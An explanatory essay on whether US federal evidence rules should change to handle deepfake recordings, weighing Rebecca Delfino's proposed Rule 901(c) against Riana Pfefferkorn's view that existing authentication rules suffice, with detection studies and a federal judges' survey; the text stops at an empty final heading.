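# Rebecca Delfino and the dispute over new evidence rules for deepfakes

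## How American courts decide whether a recording is genuine

In court, a deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording that someone has fabricated with generative AI (software that produces new content by imitating existing material) and that a party offers as genuine. American lawyers disagree about who should decide whether a disputed recording is a deepfake. Under the current federal rules, the judge first makes a fairly undemanding check, and if the recording passes, the jury decides whether it is genuine. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, argues that courts need a new rule under which the judge decides instead. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued in *“Deepfakes” in the Courtroom* (2020) that the existing requirements are enough and that a stricter standard for video would do more harm than good.

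Federal courts decide whether a recording is genuine under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied with small changes. Hansen points out in *Deepfakes May Be Fiction, But They Carry Real Evidentiary Risks In Court* that Congress enacted the rules in January 1975, the year before the first Apple computer went on sale. Courts had handled forged letters and doctored photographs long before that, but the retired federal judge Paul Grimm said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the number of people who can make a convincing fake is new.

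### What the proponent has to show

Before a jury sees an exhibit, the party offering it (the proponent) must authenticate it by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. The party that disputes it is the challenger, often called "the opponent" in court documents. Authenticity depends on what the proponent claims. At its May meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules (hereafter "the Committee"), discussed how prosecutors in child exploitation cases sometimes offer AI-generated images and say openly that they are AI-generated. Such an image is authentic, but it would be a deepfake if the prosecutor offered it as a photograph.

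Under Rule 901(a), the party offering a recording must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what that party claims. This sufficiency standard is low, because the judge considers only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. A judge may therefore have to admit a recording despite doubting it, or even being fairly sure it is fake.

Rule 901(b) gives examples of adequate proof, and four of them matter for recordings. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge. The person who filmed a video can testify that it shows what happened in front of her, but testimony from someone who didn't film it can also be enough. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa case from January 2026 that Hansen describes, the victim of a sexual assault recognized her body, clothing and room in a video, and the appeals court held that her testimony was sufficient.

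One of the listed methods is recognizing the speaker's voice. Anyone who has heard a person speak, face to face or over the telephone, may give an opinion that the voice on a recording is that person's. The witness needs no training and may have learned the voice after the recording was made. The party offering the recording can also rely on distinctive characteristics, such as the nicknames used in a voicemail, the number it came from, or a detail that few people knew. The judge considers these together with the surrounding circumstances.

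The fourth example is evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. It suits footage from an unattended security camera, because a technician can explain how the camera captures, stores and exports video. Lawyers seem to use this route rarely. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, looked for federal opinions discussing it between January 2020 and April 2026 and found nineteen. The proponent had relied on it in only two. Thirteen also mentioned a witness with knowledge. Written opinions are a skewed sample, since judges seldom write about exhibits that nobody disputes, but the count suggests that authentication often depends on human witnesses.

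Witnesses can mistake a good fake for a genuine recording. Someone who was present at an event can compare the video with her memory of it. Someone who only recognizes a voice has no such check, and a successful voice clone is by definition one that she would recognize. Pfefferkorn noted in 2020 that the best programs already needed only a few seconds of speech to imitate a speaker. The Committee has also written that a person with "knowledge" may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. Technical proof is also limited. A hash value, a short digital fingerprint that software computes from a file, can show that a copy matches the source file, but Hansen observes that it does not show that the source file depicts real events.

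### How judge and jury divide the work

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides the preliminary questions of whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege exists and whether evidence is admissible. The judge acts as a fact-finder and may consider almost any material, including hearsay, that is not privileged. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the party offering the evidence must persuade the judge that the preliminary fact is more likely than not true, which is known as the preponderance standard. Lawyers call it gatekeeping when a judge keeps evidence from the jury by deciding such a question. The familiar example is expert testimony, where the party offering it must first persuade the judge that the expert's methods are reliable.

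Rule 104(b) covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes the drafters' 1972 example of a letter that appears to come from a man called Y. If a party offers it as Y's admission, it proves nothing unless Y wrote or authorized it. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether the jury could reasonably find, by a preponderance of the evidence, that Y did, not whether he actually did. Whether a threatening voicemail is genuine is the same kind of question, so authentication ordinarily falls under Rule 104(b).

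Courts treat the two kinds of question differently because of how jurors are expected to respond. Jurors who hear a privileged confession may believe it, and an instruction to forget it will do little good, but jurors who conclude that Y never wrote the letter have no reason to hold it against Y. The Committee gave this reasoning in a note to a pending amendment, published in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). It wrote that on some questions, with Rule 901 among its examples, the jury is in as good a position as the court to determine the fact, and there is "little to no risk that the jury will be misled" or unfairly prejudiced. Much of the argument over deepfakes is about whether these two claims about jurors still hold when the exhibit is a fabrication that looks and sounds genuine.

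After a recording is admitted, the challenger can still cross-examine the witness who knew the voice, call an expert to testify about signs of fabrication, and argue in closing that the recording deserves no weight. The jury is free to disregard it. Rule 403 also lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" makes the test favor admission, so a judge who merely doubts a recording may find it hard to exclude on this ground.

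### One recording under two standards

Suppose a prosecutor offers a phone recording of a man threatening his neighbor. A witness says she knows the man's voice and recognizes it on the recording. The defense calls an expert who found irregularities in the audio. After hearing both, the judge puts the chance that the recording is genuine at 40%, but thinks a reasonable juror who trusted the witness over the expert could put it above half, say at 60%.

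The judge admits the recording under the sufficiency standard, because a reasonable jury could find it genuine, but excludes it under the preponderance standard, because 40% is less than half. The choice of standard makes no difference for most recordings, as the first and last rows below show.

| Judge's own estimate that the recording is genuine | Highest estimate a reasonable juror could reach | Sufficiency standard | Preponderance standard |
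|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | Excluded | Excluded |
| 40% | 60% | Admitted | Excluded |
| 70% | 85% | Admitted | Admitted |

A court can mistakenly accept a fake recording as real or dismiss a real one as fake. If the judge's estimate is accurate, then out of a hundred recordings like the one in the middle row, 40 are genuine and 60 are fake. Under the preponderance standard, the judge excludes all hundred. The jury hears none of the fakes, but the judge has made 40 mistakes by excluding the genuine recordings.

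The sufficiency standard lets in all hundred, so the number of mistakes depends on the jurors. If they classify 80% of the recordings correctly, fakes and genuine ones alike, they make 20 mistakes, half as many as the stricter standard produces. If they do no better than a coin toss, they make 50. The break-even point is 60% accuracy, or 75% for someone who considers accepting a fake twice as bad as losing a genuine recording. These numbers are invented, and real jurors may be better at recognizing one kind of recording than the other. But the arithmetic shows that the case for the higher standard depends heavily on how often jurors would misjudge the recordings it excludes.

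### The liar's dividend

A party with something to hide can encourage a court to dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a party gains by calling genuine evidence fake, which exists because people know how convincing fakes can be. The problem also arises outside the United States. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance in which the Council advises judges not to accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss such a claim out of hand.

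American judges already have some means of restraining the tactic. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019) a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under Rule 403 of a demonstration showing how easily someone can fake a text message. The defense had not tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021) a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because defense counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites both decisions to argue that courts can deal with the sweeping claim that nobody can believe a video any more. The decisions are less help when the challenger has some real evidence against a particular recording, which is when the choice between the two standards matters.

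### How a federal evidence rule changes

A change to Rule 901 has to pass through several bodies, some of them twice. It starts with the Committee, which advises the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy-making body. The Committee's members include judges, practicing lawyers, a Justice Department lawyer and a federal public defender. A scholar called the Reporter, currently Daniel Capra of Fordham, researches and drafts for them. Before the Committee can seek public comment on a text, the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal procedural rules, must agree to publish it. The public then normally has at least six months to respond.

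After that the Committee may withdraw the proposal, revise it or approve it. An approved text goes back to the Standing Committee, then to the Judicial Conference, and then to the Supreme Court, which must send it to Congress by May 1 of the year it is to take effect. If Congress does nothing, the rule takes effect on December 1.

Two pending amendments to Rule 104 show how long a rule change can take. The Committee voted unanimously on May 7, 2026 to seek comment on them. The Standing Committee approved publication at its June meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026), and the text was published on August 14. The amendments can take effect no earlier than December 1, 2028, more than two and a half years after the Committee's vote.

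The amendment to Rule 104(a) would write the *Bourjaily* standard into the text, requiring the proponent to prove preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence unless another rule provides otherwise. The amendment to Rule 104(b) would end the separate category for evidence whose relevance depends on a fact. Courts would decide every question of relevance by asking whether the jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant. Neither amendment would change the test for a disputed recording, because Rule 901 provides otherwise.

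The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records work on a deepfake rule at six successive meetings before May 2026. After that month's meeting, the resulting draft Rule 901(c), which is close to Delfino's latest version, was still unapproved. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date for a companion proposal, Rule 707 on openly acknowledged AI output, because the Committee would first have to publish its revised text for comment. The Committee has never published draft Rule 901(c) for comment, so that rule is unlikely to take effect sooner. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

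## Delfino's case for having the judge decide

Rebecca Delfino has published two versions of a new Rule 901(c). Her 2023 proposal would have let the judge alone decide whether any audiovisual evidence is genuine. Her 2025 proposal gives the judge that role only after the challenger has produced some evidence of a deepfake. In defense of both, she argues that jurors cannot reliably recognize a good fake and that judges are better placed to deal with one.

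### The 2023 proposal

In *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023), Delfino observed that legal scholars had discussed how to test a suspected deepfake but not who should do it. She proposed a new rule, a jury instruction and a limit on what lawyers may argue.

Under the rule, the proponent of "an item of audiovisual evidence" would still use the methods listed in Rule 901(b), such as testimony from a witness with knowledge. But the court "must decide any question about whether the evidence is admissible". Delfino meant this sentence to take the final say on authenticity from the jury, which has it under Rule 104(b), and give it to the judge under Rule 104(a). The judge would hold a hearing before trial and, after admitting a recording, instruct the jurors to accept it as genuine and order the lawyers not to suggest to them that it was a deepfake. The jurors could still decide how much the recording proved.

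In the earlier example of the man recorded threatening his neighbor, the defense expert would describe the audio's irregularities at the hearing. If the judge found the recording genuine anyway, the defense could not raise the point again before the jury.

Daniel Capra, the Committee's Reporter, reviewed the idea in a memo for the October 2023 meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Agenda for Committee Meeting*, 2023). He objected that it covered all video, including kinds that courts had handled for about a hundred years, and suggested that stricter procedures apply only when a challenger makes a credible argument. He also noticed that Delfino intended the preponderance standard but had left it out of the text. Capra explained in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024) that a similar omission from the expert testimony rule in 2000 had led many courts to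 leave the rule's requirements to the jury, which a 2023 amendment had to correct.

Delfino told Law360 that the Committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand" that October. The discussion of AI in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of October 27, 2023* (2023) refers to a presentation by Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, a law and computer science professor, but does not mention Delfino. The members agreed to hold a seminar on the subject a year later. Fordham Law News reported that the Committee chose not to take up proposals from outside academics, while Capra continued to work on one of his own.

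### The 2025 proposal

In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, Delfino (2025) offered the Committee a revised text with three steps. First, the challenger must present "evidence sufficient to support a factual finding" that generative AI manipulated or fabricated at least part of the item. This is the usual sufficiency standard, now applied to the challenger. If the challenger offers only an accusation, the challenge fails and the ordinary rules apply.

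If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must authenticate the item under Rule 901(b) and also provide "additional proof establishing its reliability". Delfino says this proof could come from forensic analysis, expert testimony or digital verification. The judge then decides under Rule 104(a), by the preponderance standard, whether to admit the item.

In the neighbor case, the defense expert could trigger the rule if the irregularities pointed to generative AI. The witness who recognized the man's voice would satisfy Rule 901(b), but the prosecutor would need something more, perhaps an examination of the phone.

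Two of the changes answer Capra's criticisms. The rule no longer applies to undisputed videos, and its text now names Rule 104(a). Delfino also widened the rule to cover emails and text messages by replacing "audiovisual" with "computer-generated or other electronic evidence", and then narrowed it to fabrication by "generative artificial intelligence".

She chose the word "generative", which the Committee later adopted, because rival drafts referred to artificial intelligence in general. She feared that a party could use such a rule against an automatic transcript, or against security footage merely sharpened with an AI filter. But the new rule's narrower wording does not cover an audio file spliced by hand, however convincing the result, and a challenger may be able to show that a recording is fake without being able to show what made it.

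The text also leaves open whether the challenger needs an expert. In her commentary, Delfino calls for expert testimony, forensic evidence or analysis by AI-detection software, but the rule requires only sufficient evidence. Capra had given the example of a person who says a video shows him at the bank on a day he spent in the hospital. Hospital records might persuade a reasonable jury that the video is fake, and the text does not clearly rule them out. Delfino had considered a stricter version in late 2024. According to Gizmodo's *How Do We Stop Deepfakes From Tricking Juries?*, it would have required the challenger to obtain a forensic expert's opinion well before trial and normally to pay for it.

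The other is how much additional proof of reliability is enough. Delfino treats reliability as separate from authenticity, and says that a perfect forgery could be "technically" authenticated and still be false. But a forged recording of a threat is not what the prosecutor claims it is, so it is not authentic either. Her extra requirement is better understood as demanding stronger proof of the same fact. Suppose the voice witness convinces the judge that the recording is 70% likely to be genuine, and the prosecutor has no other proof. The recording passes the preponderance standard, but the text seems to require the judge to exclude it because there is no additional proof.

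### Five claims behind the proposals

Delfino's argument for both versions depends on five claims:

1. The usual methods of authentication fail against good fakes.
2. Jurors cannot detect fakes and overrate their ability to do so.
3. Judges would do better.
4. Judges already decide similar questions.
5. A clear procedure also protects genuine recordings.

### Do the usual methods fail?

Delfino argues that even someone who was present at an event may be a poor check on a recording of it, because watching a fake can alter that person's memory. She told Gizmodo about studies in which fabricated videos led people to give false testimony about events they had witnessed. Metadata, the information in a file about when and how a device made it, can also be forged. A recording's consistency with the rest of the evidence does little to show that it is real. Harvard Law School's *Does AI Threaten to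 Destabilize the Criminal Trial?* notes that synthetic evidence can now look and sound authentic and match the surrounding facts.

These are good reasons to distrust any single method, but weaker reasons to distrust several together. Delfino relied on combinations in 2023, when she wrote that the methods in Rule 901(b) "have stood the test of time". A forger who has fooled the voice witness may still have to explain why the original file is missing from the phone. The claim supports asking for more proof when there is a real dispute, but it does not settle who should weigh that proof.

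### Can jurors tell?

In 2023 Delfino relied mainly on an experiment by Nils Köbis, Barbora Doležalová and Ivan Soraperra, published in 2021 as *Fooled Twice*. More than 200 people watched real and deepfake videos, guessed which were fake and said how confident they were. Some first read a short warning about the dangers of deepfakes, some earned money for correct answers, and a control group received neither. Participants could not reliably pick out the fakes, tended to mistake them for real videos and overestimated their skill. The researchers concluded that the problem was a lack of ability rather than motivation.

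Delfino's 2025 paper also cites a 2024 review by Alena Birrer and Natascha Just of the University of Zurich, which covers 22 experiments on how well people and software detect deepfakes. On average, people identified deepfakes correctly 63.3% of the time. They did better with high-resolution images, famous faces and people of their own age, gender or race. In these experiments too, many people were overconfident.

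That average is just above the 60% break-even point in the earlier example of a hundred disputed recordings, if jurors are equally accurate with fakes and genuine recordings. It hardly shows that jurors are useless, though it falls short of the 75% needed by someone who considers accepting a fake twice as bad as rejecting a genuine one.

Newer results are worse. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They performed at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text, and they were most confident about the kind of material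 they judged worst.

People in the 2021 experiment were too willing to believe fake videos. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found the same tendency for images and audio, but their participants too readily dismissed real videos as fake. The two studies used different material, so this difference may not mean the public has changed. The finding about video does fit Delfino's other worry about jurors, that people who know about deepfakes will stop believing real recordings.

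Together the studies are strong evidence that people cannot tell whether a recording is real just by looking and listening. But jurors also hear who made the recording and where it has been since, watch witnesses under cross-examination, and may hear from experts. None of these experiments measured how well people decide with that help.

### Would judges do better?

Delfino's evidence about judges is indirect. In one comparison she cites, 15% of judges and 49% of mock jurors accepted a hypothetical defense lawyer's fallacious argument that some DNA evidence was irrelevant. In another study, 167 federal magistrate judges were less prone than laypeople to some errors of reasoning but just as prone to others, including hindsight bias. Researchers have also found that judges can sometimes disregard information they are not supposed to use.

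None of this research tested judges on deepfakes. Delfino acknowledged in 2023 that no published study had, and wrote that the judiciary "may fare no better than juries". However, the abstract of her 2025 paper refers to research "demonstrating that judges are better equipped than jurors" to assess digital evidence. The paper cites no study that compares them on that task.

Her better argument is that a judge could take a detailed course in detecting deepfakes once and use it in many cases, while a court could hardly put every jury through one. Birrer and Just found that a detailed walkthrough of examples, which taught people to recognize particular flaws, worked best. Immediate feedback helped only a little, and warnings and payments did not improve detection. Delfino slightly weakens her point in her 2025 paper by describing the people in the 2021 experiment as trained in detection techniques.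 By her own earlier account, they received only a warning or a payment, so their failure is not evidence against proper training.

It is unclear whether judges trained to spot deepfakes could detect the latest ones. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that legal training gave no advantage. This does not refute Delfino, because their abstract has no separate figure for judges and a law degree does not teach people to spot deepfakes. But it does remove any presumption that judges without such training are better at it than laypeople.

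Wang, Cerrone and Sevier defend the judge's role in another way. They still want the judge to apply the preponderance standard once a challenger has given a specific reason for suspicion, because the judge can call for technical screening, expert help and an inquiry into where the file came from. Under Rule 104(a), the judge can also consider material that the jury could not hear. The DNA comparison is more relevant to this work, since it tested how people handle an argument about technical evidence. But a jury can hear experts too, so this defense still needs evidence that judges use such help better.

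### Do judges already decide similar questions?

Judges decide some facts that jurors could easily decide. Delfino gives the example of an eavesdropper who hears a client confess to his lawyer. The privilege may depend on whether the client knew someone else was within earshot. A jury could answer that, but it would have to hear about the confession first, so the judge decides instead. For the same reason, judges decide whether a confession was voluntary.

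Complexity is also a concern with scientific evidence. The hearing on whether an expert's method is valid can be very long. In one DNA case that Delfino cites, it spanned twelve weeks and filled about five thousand pages of transcript.

Her remaining example supports her case less well. She imagines a man sued over a bar fight who may have tried to bribe the bartender, and notes that some courts have the judge decide whether he did. But *Huddleston*, the Supreme Court decision that set the sufficiency standard for federal courts, was also about a defendant's other misconduct, and it left the jury to decide whether the misconduct had occurred.

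The comparison with privilege also has a weakness. By the Committee's reasoning, jurors who hear a privileged confession have a reason to rely on it, but jurors who reject an exhibit as fake do not. Delfino therefore needs evidence that a fake video continues to influence people who have rejected it. Grimm and Grossman made that claim in a 2023 submission to the Committee, citing research on how strongly video affects memory. If they are right, the comparison is much stronger.

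The precedents on expert testimony and confessions support only part of the 2023 proposal. They support a stricter test for admitting a recording, but not an instruction that the jury must treat it as genuine. A judge who admits expert testimony, or a confession he or she finds voluntary, does not order the jury to believe it.

### Would genuine recordings be safer?

Delfino told Law360 in 2024 that before long, any case with images or voices could face an allegation of fakery. She worries that parties will hesitate to offer real recordings, and that lawyers will exploit the liar's dividend in front of confused juries. The 2025 proposal addresses the crudest version of this tactic by requiring the challenger to present evidence before the proponent has to do anything extra. Courts often require a similar showing already, so the main benefit would be to make the practice uniform.

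The proposal could make things worse for genuine recordings that face a serious challenge. The challenger needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to suspect AI, while the proponent must persuade the judge and find additional proof. Someone who recorded a real threat on a phone she has since lost might not be able to do that. Under the 2023 proposal, she would have had more protection after winning the hearing, because the other side could no longer tell the jury that her recording was fake. But a deepfake that the judge had mistaken for real would have had the same protection.

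### What would the jury be told?

In his October 2023 memo, Capra also argued that jurors who know about deepfakes may decide for themselves whether a video is real, whatever the judge tells them, and without having heard the evidence from the hearing. He thought it would confuse them to be told that they must judge the authenticity of telephone calls and diaries, "but when it comes to videos --- hands off".

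Delfino replied that jurors do not ask why the judge decides whether to admit expert testimony or hearsay, and would not ask why the judge had kept out an unreliable recording. An instruction could deal with any remaining confusion, and her sample tells jurors not to speculate about evidence the court has excluded. This is a fair answer for excluded recordings, but Capra was asking about the recordings the jury sees.

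Delfino's 2025 paper is unclear about how much the judge would decide. In one place she says that the revised proposal keeps the "final decision" on authenticity with the court. Later she says that judges would only check for basic reliability and would not determine "the ultimate truth of the evidence". She also describes the judge's question as whether an item is so unreliable that no reasonable jury should consider it, which is close to the sufficiency standard she wants to replace.

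The rule's wording supports the more modest reading. The rule covers only admissibility and, unlike the 2023 plan, includes no instruction to accept the recording and no order to the lawyers. Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to give the jury evidence about how much to trust an exhibit. On this reading, the man accused of threatening his neighbor could lose the hearing and still call his expert at trial.

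Capra had suggested much the same arrangement in 2023, when he said that Delfino's proposal "could productively be cut in half." The judge would apply the preponderance standard, and the jury could still reject whatever the judge admitted. He expected Delfino to object because she does not trust jurors to recognize a fake. The arrangement would avoid the confusion he described, but lawyers could still tell juries that genuine recordings are fake, which her 2023 proposal was meant to stop.

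## The case that existing rules are enough

Riana Pfefferkorn, a former litigator, has held much the same position since her 2020 article. In *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* (2025), she wrote that the courts' existing methods were still sufficient. She told Stanford students the same in a talk summarized in Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026).

Pfefferkorn and Delfino agree on much of the problem. Delfino cites Pfefferkorn's account of it, and both expect fakes that are hard to expose, false claims that genuine recordings are fake, and jurors who doubt everything. They disagree about the remedy. Pfefferkorn argues that courts have long experience with forgery, that judges already have the tools they need, that few deepfakes reach court, and that a higher standard would hurt honest litigants. She told Law360 that courts were handling deepfakes "ably enough", but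 that it would be worth revisiting whether the existing rules are adequate.

### A long history of forgery

Pfefferkorn uses an 1869 fraud case to show that American courts have been exposing doctored photographs for 150 years. Prosecutors charged a photographer with fraud for selling portraits in which ghosts appeared beside living sitters. Professional photographers testified about how he could have faked them, and pointed out that the sitter's shadow and the ghost's fell in different directions. Pfefferkorn adds that commentators in the 1990s expected Photoshop to cause a crisis of truth, and that people adapted to it.

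The 1869 case is a weaker precedent than it looks. The photographer won, as Pfefferkorn mentions in a footnote. The pictures were also the subject of the prosecution, not disputed proof of something else, so the case offers little evidence of how well courts screen exhibits.

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, explains that judges treated a photograph as an illustration of a witness's testimony, so a witness had to vouch for its accuracy. Surveillance cameras often record events that nobody saw, so courts began to admit their footage if the proponent showed that the process that made it was reliable. Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt who opposes a new deepfake rule, sees this history as a ready framework for handling deepfakes. But courts also created special requirements for a new kind of evidence, which is roughly what Delfino wants them to do.

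The main objection to the historical argument is that forgery has become cheaper, better and easier. In 2020 Pfefferkorn cited a journalist who had spent two weeks and $552 making a deepfake. In 2026 Cheng wrote that anyone can make one in seconds with public tools, although many are still unconvincing. Pfefferkorn expected this improvement and warned that, although fakes were then easy to spot, courts would soon need experts to catch them. The history is good evidence that courts can learn to recognize a new technique, but weaker evidence that they can cope with large numbers of fakes, because older forgeries took skill and time, which kept them rare.

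### Tools that judges already have

Besides cross-examining witnesses and calling experts, a party challenging a video can demand the original file before trial and ask who has had access to it. Pfefferkorn thinks the simplest method is for the person in the video to testify that it is fake. That is risky for a criminal defendant, who has a right not to testify and whom the jury may not believe. She also describes a British custody case in which a mother submitted a doctored recording of the father threatening her. His lawyers obtained the original file and used its metadata to show that the recording had been doctored.

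Examining the device that held a file can reveal more than examining the file alone, according to a Forbes article by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprinted for its May meeting. A genuine photo usually sits among others on the phone, with consistent dates and file names, while a fabricated text message may have no matching entry in the phone's database or backups. Courts don't need a new rule to order such an examination, but the phone may be lost, or may belong to someone outside the case.

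In her 2026 talk, Pfefferkorn suggested that judges could also require a witness who was at the scene, rather than accept one who merely recognizes the person in a recording. A minority of courts already read the rule this way. This would address the problem of witnesses fooled by a cloned voice, but it would also make some genuine recordings harder to use. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa case in which a woman recognized her own body and bedroom in a video, she had been asleep during the assault. A judge who insisted on a witness to the event could have excluded that video. The Iowa Supreme Court has since upheld the conviction (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). Pfefferkorn's suggestion would therefore set a higher standard for some recordings without changing the text of the rule, which is hard to reconcile with her warning about higher standards.

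*Deepfakes in Court*, a University of Chicago Legal Forum essay on national security cases, proposes a hearing well before trial, where the judge would hear both sides and then apply the Rule 403 test to the recording. If the recording passed, the jury would decide whether it was genuine.

Others have also concluded that existing law is enough. Jonathan Mayer, formerly the Justice Department's chief AI officer, told NBC News that the department had generally reached that view, though he warned that the situation could change quickly. In October, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reported on the council's guidance, which creates no new law. Lee says the guidance explains how to apply existing principles, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination.

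The best reply is that these tools give the judge more information but leave the sufficiency standard as low as before. In the earlier example of the man recorded threatening his neighbor, the judge could hold a hearing, order an examination of the phone, and still have to treat a probably fake recording as sufficiently authenticated. Rule 403 might not help, because it favors admission. Grimm and Grossman would reverse this for suspected fakes by requiring the proponent to show that the recording's value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect.

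The reply is strongest when the evidence is mixed. If the examiner found no trace of the recording on the phone that supposedly made it, perhaps no reasonable juror could find it more likely than not that the recording is genuine, and the judge could exclude it under the current standard. Better investigation can therefore keep out many fakes without a new rule. The higher standard matters for recordings that remain doubtful after a thorough inquiry, so its value depends partly on how common such recordings are.

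### How often fakes reach court

Pfefferkorn wrote in 2025 that the feared "tsunami" of deepfakes had not arrived. By her 2026 talk, she still knew of no case in which a lawyer had knowingly offered one as evidence. She thinks professional ethics may be the reason. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt for their own lawyers, forbid lawyers to offer evidence they know is false and generally allow them to refuse to offer evidence they reasonably believe is false. In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), the Supreme Court said that a lawyer may not help a client present false evidence. A lawyer who used a deepfake would risk losing their license to practice.

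Ethics rules also discourage lawyers from calling genuine evidence fake, since they prohibit frivolous arguments. But Pfefferkorn acknowledges that lawyers can still often make this claim without breaking the rules, because an argument is frivolous only if it is both baseless and made without a reasonable inquiry.

The duty not to offer false evidence depends on what the lawyer knows. A client who makes a convincing fake can deceive the lawyer as well as the court, and people who represent themselves have no law license to lose. According to Starling Lab, a few of them have tried to use deepfakes and judges rejected the evidence, but these are only the attempts that someone noticed. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she thinks AI-generated evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knows of no central place where courts can record it. Scott Schlegel,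 a Louisiana judge, said his wife could easily clone his voice and take a fake threat to a courthouse, where a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time". Requests for restraining orders usually go to state courts, so a shortage of federal cases is little evidence of how often such requests rely on deepfakes.

The lack of cases was also Capra's main reason for waiting. In 2014, the Committee had rejected a general rule for authenticating digital evidence because it considered the existing rules flexible enough. When it took up deepfakes in 2023, Capra found no reported decisions about them, and he wrote in several memos that "there would be little for Rule 901(c) to do". e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024) describes how he also rejected Grimm and Grossman's version of the rule. Gizmodo reported that he thought it might be wise to see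 how judges managed first, but that he also warned that deepfakes might be "a true watershed moment". His objection depended on the facts at the time, and by April 2026 he was arguing for publishing a draft.

### The survey of federal judges

In December 2025, the Committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to find out how often judges encountered the problem. The Center surveyed all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialized courts, from January 15 to 30, 2026. It received 931 responses, a response rate of 45%.

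Fifteen judges said that a litigant in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Another 914 said this had never happened, and two did not answer. Ten of the 15 had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the district and magistrate judges among the 15 had seen these challenges only in civil cases.

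The Center also asked whether the authentication rules should change to address deepfake challenges:

| Experience of deepfake challenges | Wanted the rules amended | Did not | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had met one | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Had met none | 487 | 402 | 55% |

Each side can cite part of this table to support its position. Starling Lab's summary of Pfefferkorn's talk includes the five judges out of 15 but omits the 487. Capra's April 2026 memo reports that most respondents favored a rule but omits that most of those with experience opposed one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May that no amendment was needed "at least for now" and said it had taken into account how few judges had dealt with the issue.

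Fifteen judges are too few to show that judges stop wanting a new rule once they have handled a real challenge. If someone picked 15 judges at random from a large group in which 55% favored a change, five or fewer would favor it about 8% of the time. Some of the challenges were also poor tests of the rules. The Center could trace only four of the cases. In one, the challenger's expert report was late, so the court's order offered little guidance. Another was about a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence, and in a third, the court's records showed no sign of a dispute.

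A larger problem is that the Center counted challenges, so its count would miss deepfakes that nobody suspected and include genuine recordings that someone called fake. More than half the judges invited did not reply, and the Center did not ask state judges. The survey is good evidence that few federal judges were hearing arguments about deepfakes in early 2026, but it cannot show how many fakes they had admitted.

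The survey also suggests that courts may not be handling the issue consistently. Of the 17 judges who described what they had done, including the two who skipped the opening question, eight had required the challenger to make some initial showing and nine had not. Among judges with no experience of a challenge, 82% said they would require an initial showing, but they disagreed about what kind. Of the 679 who described it, 42% wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit; 35% would accept a reasoned argument; and 3% wanted an expert. These results support a uniform threshold for challengers, but they do not show that the proponent should then have to meet the preponderance standard.

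In the last of the four traced cases, *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case against that person dismissed without explaining why, so the court never ruled on the evidence. The details emerged in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The Center's memorandum does not establish that the informant used AI.

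*Hernandez* shows that a search of published decisions can miss a serious fabrication. It is a weaker argument for changing Rule 901, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply in grand jury proceedings. Neither of Delfino's proposals would have prevented the indictment.

### The cost to honest litigants

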